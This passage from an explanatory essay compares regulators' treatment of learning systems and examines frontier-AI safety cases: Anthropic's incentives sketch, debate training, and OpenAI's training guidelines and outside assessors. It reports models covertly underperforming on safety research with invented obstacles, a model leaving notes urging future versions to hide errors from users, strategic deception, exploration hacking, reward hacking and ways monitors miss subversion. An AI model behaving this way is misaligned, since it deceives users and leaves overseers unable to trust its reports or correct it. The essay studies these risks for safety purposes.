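| Pre-Cert pilot | Chiefly the organization | The maker, with a shorter FDA review for all but the lowest-risk products |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Changes described in advance for one system, in some cases with no outside assessor | The provider |
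| UN Regulation 156 | An organization's update system, and each type of vehicle | The maker, and the authority if an approved feature changes |
| EASA's learning assurance | A fixed model, with evidence about how the developer made it | The developer, with EASA involved for significant changes |

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) comes closest to certifying a learning procedure. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act could work the same way if assessors required similar detail. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot and UN Regulation 156 both concern an organization's competence, but under Regulation 156 an update still goes back to the regulator if it affects something the regulator approved.

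None of the five regulators excuses the maker from checking a new version. They differ over whether an outsider must also review it before release. EASA, which goes furthest in requiring outside review, does not yet provide for models that keep learning in operation.

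## Safety cases based on how a frontier model is trained

Under all the regulators' schemes, someone still tests each new version, which works well if a wrong answer is easy to define and common enough to count. Tests are weaker evidence for the most capable language models, known as frontier models, because a model may recognise a test and the worst harms may be too rare to appear in one. Some researchers therefore argue that if training never rewarded deception or sabotage, the model should have no tendency towards either, even in situations nobody has tested. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release, and counts training as part of development.

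### Anthropic's incentives sketch

In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of three safety cases for models capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Two of them are for a model that might be malign, and rely on catching it by either reading its internal representations or monitoring its actions. The third, an incentives analysis, is meant to show that training did not make the model malign. Anthropic presented the sketches as hypothetical, not as company policy, and thought none fully succeeded.

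The incentives analysis concerns a model that a developer wants to use to monitor other models and grade their work. The model has done well enough on tests of sabotage skills that the developer can't rule out that it could undermine the monitoring and grading, so the developer has to show that it isn't inclined to.

Pretraining on a huge body of text teaches a language model to write like many kinds of speaker, some of them deceptive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model using scores from a *preference model*, which is itself trained on people's choices between answers. If deceptive answers score well, RLHF could make the model write mostly like the deceptive speakers. Anthropic focuses on *strategic deception*, in which a model tries to create a false belief in the user or the preference model because of what it expects the belief to lead to.

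The developer gives the model a scratchpad for its reasoning, which the preference model never sees. Prompts and extra training raise the rate of deception to between 10% and 90%, so that there are plenty of deceptive and honest answers to compare. A weaker model that lacks the skills for sabotage labels each scratchpad as deceptive or not. The developer then compares the preference model's scores for the two groups, sorts the scratchpads into clusters to see whether any kind of deception scores well, and runs the RLHF training to see whether deception becomes rarer. The argument requires that honest answers score higher on average, that no deceptive cluster scores above the average honest answer, and that deception declines throughout training.

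Averages alone could mislead the developer. In the hypothetical example below, 20% of answers start out deceptive, and they score 0.5 on average, compared with 0.6 for honest answers. But a small group of the deceptive answers, flattering lies, scores 0.8. Suppose that training multiplies each group's share by e^(kr), where r is its average score and k is the amount of training, and then rescales the shares to total 100%.

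| Kind of answer | Average score | Share at the start | After a little training (k = 2) | After much more (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 80% | 82% | 67% |
| Flattering lies | 0.8 | 5% | 8% | 31% |
| Other deception | 0.4 | 15% | 10% | 2% |

Total deception falls from 20% to 18% and then rises to 33%. A developer who compared only the averages, or who stopped tracking early, would conclude that training discouraged deception. Clustering would probably reveal the flattering lies here. But if these lies made up 0.1% of answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one, too few to form a cluster.

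The same experiment can test other behaviour. For instance, before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have compared the scores its new reward gave to flattering and candid answers. That might have exposed the problem before release, but only if somebody had thought to test for flattery.

### From rewards to behaviour in use

Even a perfect experiment would show only what the RLHF training rewards. To draw conclusions about the model in use, Anthropic also needs assumptions about the starting model, the scratchpad and generalization. It says that it does not consider these assumptions watertight.

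The argument assumes that the pretrained model doesn't deceive in a consistent way when it works as a monitor or grader, which the developer must establish by other means. In a series of updates, the current model would take the pretrained model's place. If it is honest and the update doesn't reward deception, the next model should be honest too, and so on through the series. But small increases in deception that the experiment fails to detect would add up. A deception rate of 0.1% that grew by a fifth with each update would reach about 8% after 24 updates.

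If the rewards are neutral towards deception, any deception the pretrained model already showed can also survive training. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that deceives 1% of the time and so can change the result of an evaluation by at most 1%, which may be acceptable. The same rate is harder to accept in a monitor. If a monitor checks a million actions, 100 of which are attacks, and lies about 1% of the actions, it tells 10,000 lies, enough to hide every attack.

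Anthropic's second assumption is that if training rewards deception the model plans silently, it also rewards deception planned in the scratchpad. Otherwise the experiment could miss silently planned deception. But the scratchpad may not reflect the model's real reasoning, and Anthropic points out that artificially raising the rate of deception could make it even less faithful if the developer trains on the scratchpad text. The developer also has to hide the scratchpad from every grader, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have failed to do with chains of thought in real training runs.

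The argument depends most on an assumption about generalization. Anthropic assumes that if RLHF gives the model a trait that makes it more deceptive in use, the trait will also show up as deception during RLHF. This is plausible for a broad trait, but Anthropic gives a counterexample in which training makes the model plan more and the planning leads to scheming only in unfamiliar situations. The developer could run the model in such situations with a scratchpad, but the model might behave differently without one.

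The work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which cheating on programming tasks led to sabotage, bears on the same assumption. An incentives analysis that looked only for rewarded sabotage would probably have found none, whereas one that also looked for rewarded cheating might have revealed the risk. The developer therefore has to check whether training rewards any behaviour that could generalize into the one it fears, and nobody has a complete list of such behaviours.

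The sketch also leaves out the training that matters most in the newest models. Anthropic assumed that the best public models would have had long reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, with rewards for final outcomes. It supposed that a monitor could be trained with simpler RLHF instead, which is easier to analyse. Even a successful argument would therefore cover only the monitor, not the model being monitored.

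### Training for honesty through debate

While an incentives analysis examines an existing reward, *debate* is a way of designing one to reward honesty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Staff may be unable to judge the agent's work if it is more skilled than they are. So a second copy of the model looks for flaws in the first one's answer, the two argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally skilled opponent.

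The safety case has four main claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The work it does can tolerate some errors.

The first claim depends on *exploration*, the range of behaviour that a model tries during training, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. Suppose the winning honest argument on some topic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any attempt. After 1,000 attempts, there is still about a 90% chance that the model has never tried it, and training may have settled on a weaker, less honest strategy. More attempts would solve this problem, and example debates written by people might too.

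A capable model might also avoid certain behaviour on purpose, so that training can't reinforce it. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and extra attempts don't fix it. The model's scores might level off as if it had mastered the game, so Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee about exploration as well as good scores. Anthropic's experiment is also vulnerable to exploration hacking, though presumably only if the pretrained model is already consistently deceptive.

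The second claim can fail because the judge may reward dishonest arguments, so a better debater need not be a more honest one. If the judge shares a common mistake, the agent that repeats it wins. A dishonest debater may also build an argument so long that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step.

Even if the first two claims hold at the end of training, they hold only for the kinds of question used in training. Research raises new kinds, and an agent that was honest on the old questions may not be honest on the new ones. Buhl and colleagues therefore want debate training to continue online, meaning during deployment. The company keeps setting up debates about the agent's real work and updates the agent on the results, so that training penalizes dishonest habits that start to succeed in the new setting.

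Theoretical guarantees for this kind of learning often limit the total number of mistakes without ruling out any particular one. Suppose the number of dishonest answers grows with the square root of the number of tasks. The agent would give about 100 in its first 10,000 tasks, or 1%, and about 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. Training can respond only after a mistake, which is why the safety case needs the fourth claim. A company can tolerate a false result that wastes a week's work, but not a single leak of the model's weights, so the safety case doesn't cover an agent that could leak them.

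Most of the schemes described so far manage or forbid learning in use, but the safety argument in the debate sketch fails if learning stops. An assessor would have to examine the debates, the judges and the updates instead of one fixed model. The proofs available for small models don't cover this procedure, and Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They value the sketch mainly as a guide to research, and it became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

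### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has begun to ask for similar arguments about real training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the day it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

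*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the required documentation, which covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Containment and monitoring add protection in case the training argument is wrong.

For alignment training, OpenAI wants both automated and human reviews of the data. A reinforcement-learning *environment* is a task and the means of scoring it, and a faulty one can reward cheating. AI agents search for faulty environments and repair them, and developers adjust the graders to penalise cheating. These measures address in practice Anthropic's question about what training rewards, and they extend to the long, outcome-based training that Anthropic's sketch set aside.

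The reviews have to be thorough. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 environments reward some form of cheating. A person who checks 500 environments at random has about a 61% chance of missing all 100. An automated reviewer that reads all 100,000 and catches 90% of the flawed ones still misses ten, and a model may practise cheating on each of those many times. If the reviewer is an AI agent similar to the model in training, it could also overlook the same loopholes that the model exploits.

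OpenAI also wants alignment measured during the training run. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists alignment evaluations, backtests, worst-case stress tests and analysis of earlier runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block it from going further. Such a threshold could still miss a model that recognises tests but has stopped mentioning them. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, and OpenAI had already stated this as its practice when the accidental grading happened.

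Before a run continues, someone from another team writes a dissent report with any flaws they find in the safety case and an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The people in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new problem undermines the case.

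Two further guidelines apply after a failure. Researchers should look for the cause of serious misalignment by repeating parts of the training, for instance with one ingredient removed. This could help explain a regression like GPT-6.1's. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company should also be able to trace where a misaligned model helped produce data or grade other models. The owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues showed why such tracing is worth doing.

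OpenAI said it was already implementing the guidelines and expected to revise them. Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of the current position, but that even the whole list would not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. OpenAI concedes part of this, since it calls the guidelines early practices and doesn't claim to meet the standard used in aviation.

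Mowshowitz also worries about safety cases that list risks and answer each one. Such a list leaves out any risk that nobody thought of. The dissent report partly addresses this because its author's job is to look for omissions. But the author works for OpenAI and draws on much the same experience as the training team.

He would like more people to hold a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't limited to one level of management. The leaders' vetoes are not independent checks, because all the leaders read a document that the training team wrote. More vetoes would also stop more harmless runs, which a company in a race may resist. His other main request is that an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. That seems right for a safety case about dispositions,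 because a blocked attempt, though it causes no harm, is direct evidence against the claim that training left the model with no disposition to misbehave.

### A separate review for each stage

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

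During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, not yet on the model's alignment. Once employees start using the model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's Slack and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before broader use inside the company.

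The inference from a model's training to its dispositions matters most when the model leaves the sandbox. A mistaken inference does less harm during research, because the sandbox may still contain the model and the run produces evidence for the next review. But each stage also changes the conditions of use, the subject of premise 5 of the argument for inherited assurance. A model that never tried to get round a restriction in a sandbox may have had little reason to, whereas an agent working for an employee meets restrictions that keep it from finishing a task.

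Staged reviews partly answer a criticism by Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety-critical tradition. They argue that alignment safety cases depart from established practice and neglect the *through-life* view, in which a safety case follows a system from design through operation. This criticism applies to the incentives sketch, which assumes the pretrained model is honest, examines one stage of training, and relies on an assumption to extend its conclusion to deployment.

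The 2024 sketches were not offered as complete safety cases. Anthropic wrote that a full case might run to hundreds of pages, and that the sketches were useful for showing which problems need research. That is a fair defence of the sketches, but not of an incomplete case that a company uses to decide whether to continue training. OpenAI now starts its documentation before a reinforcement-learning run continues, and the documentation leads to further reviews, which is closer to the through-life approach. The September guidelines still start after pretraining, when the mixture of speakers that worried Anthropic is already in the model.

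### Outside assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and calls for independent assessment of safety controls. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

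| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | One run at first; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not settled |
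| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations that follow training | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the closest to an argument from training. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

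1. Training did not incentivize subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first claim is process evidence, and Apollo will need to see which behaviour the rewards favoured. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says the access OpenAI has agreed to includes relevant code and data, results of reinforcement-learning runs with rewards and available reasoning traces, and permission to question intermediate versions of a model. With these, Apollo could make a comparison similar to Anthropic's on a real run, checking whether attempts that involved subversion earned higher rewards than other attempts. OpenAI has already published one finding that calls for such a check. During training, GPT-5.6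 Sol began leaving notes for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

The second and third claims are product evidence, and both depend on the fourth. Suppose OpenAI's monitors flag no subversion in 100,000 internal sessions. The rate of subversion that the monitors would flag is then below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. If they catch only one attempt in five, the true rate could be as high as 15 in 100,000. A red team has the same difficulty if a model can make subversion look like ordinary failure.

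A recent finding about GPT-6 Astra casts doubt on the fourth claim. OpenAI researchers noticed that on safety and alignment tasks the model added needless prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that the model completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

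Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model treats the tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. If so, the underperformance is a poor example of subversion, but it is still covert behaviour that the monitors missed and that slows safety research. The pattern was new, since GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown it. Anthropic's assumption about scratchpads faces the same difficulty, because an experiment that sorts written reasoning into deceptive and honest would have labelled most of these sessions honest.

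Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Its announcement gave no findings or start date. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can speak only to authorized employees chosen by OpenAI, although it can suggest candidates. To publish something an employee told it, Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof, and it may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Readers may therefore learn that Apollo doubts a claim without seeing why.

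Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments and the choice of assessors, but objected that the assessments fall short of what OpenAI had promised. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The pilots are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the one OpenAI agreed to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from the promise, and said the terms made it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

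OpenAI replied that its rules have to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the assessors' independence, and that the industry has no standard for such work yet. It calls these agreements a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second engagement of about eight weeks in early 2027, with wider access and information on how evaluation results affect release decisions.

Mowshowitz's most important objection for inherited assurance is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This leaves premise 3, that the approved procedure is the one that ran, unchecked. Apollo may notice a departure from the rules in the training records it sees, but only for the models and periods whose records OpenAI has agreed to share.
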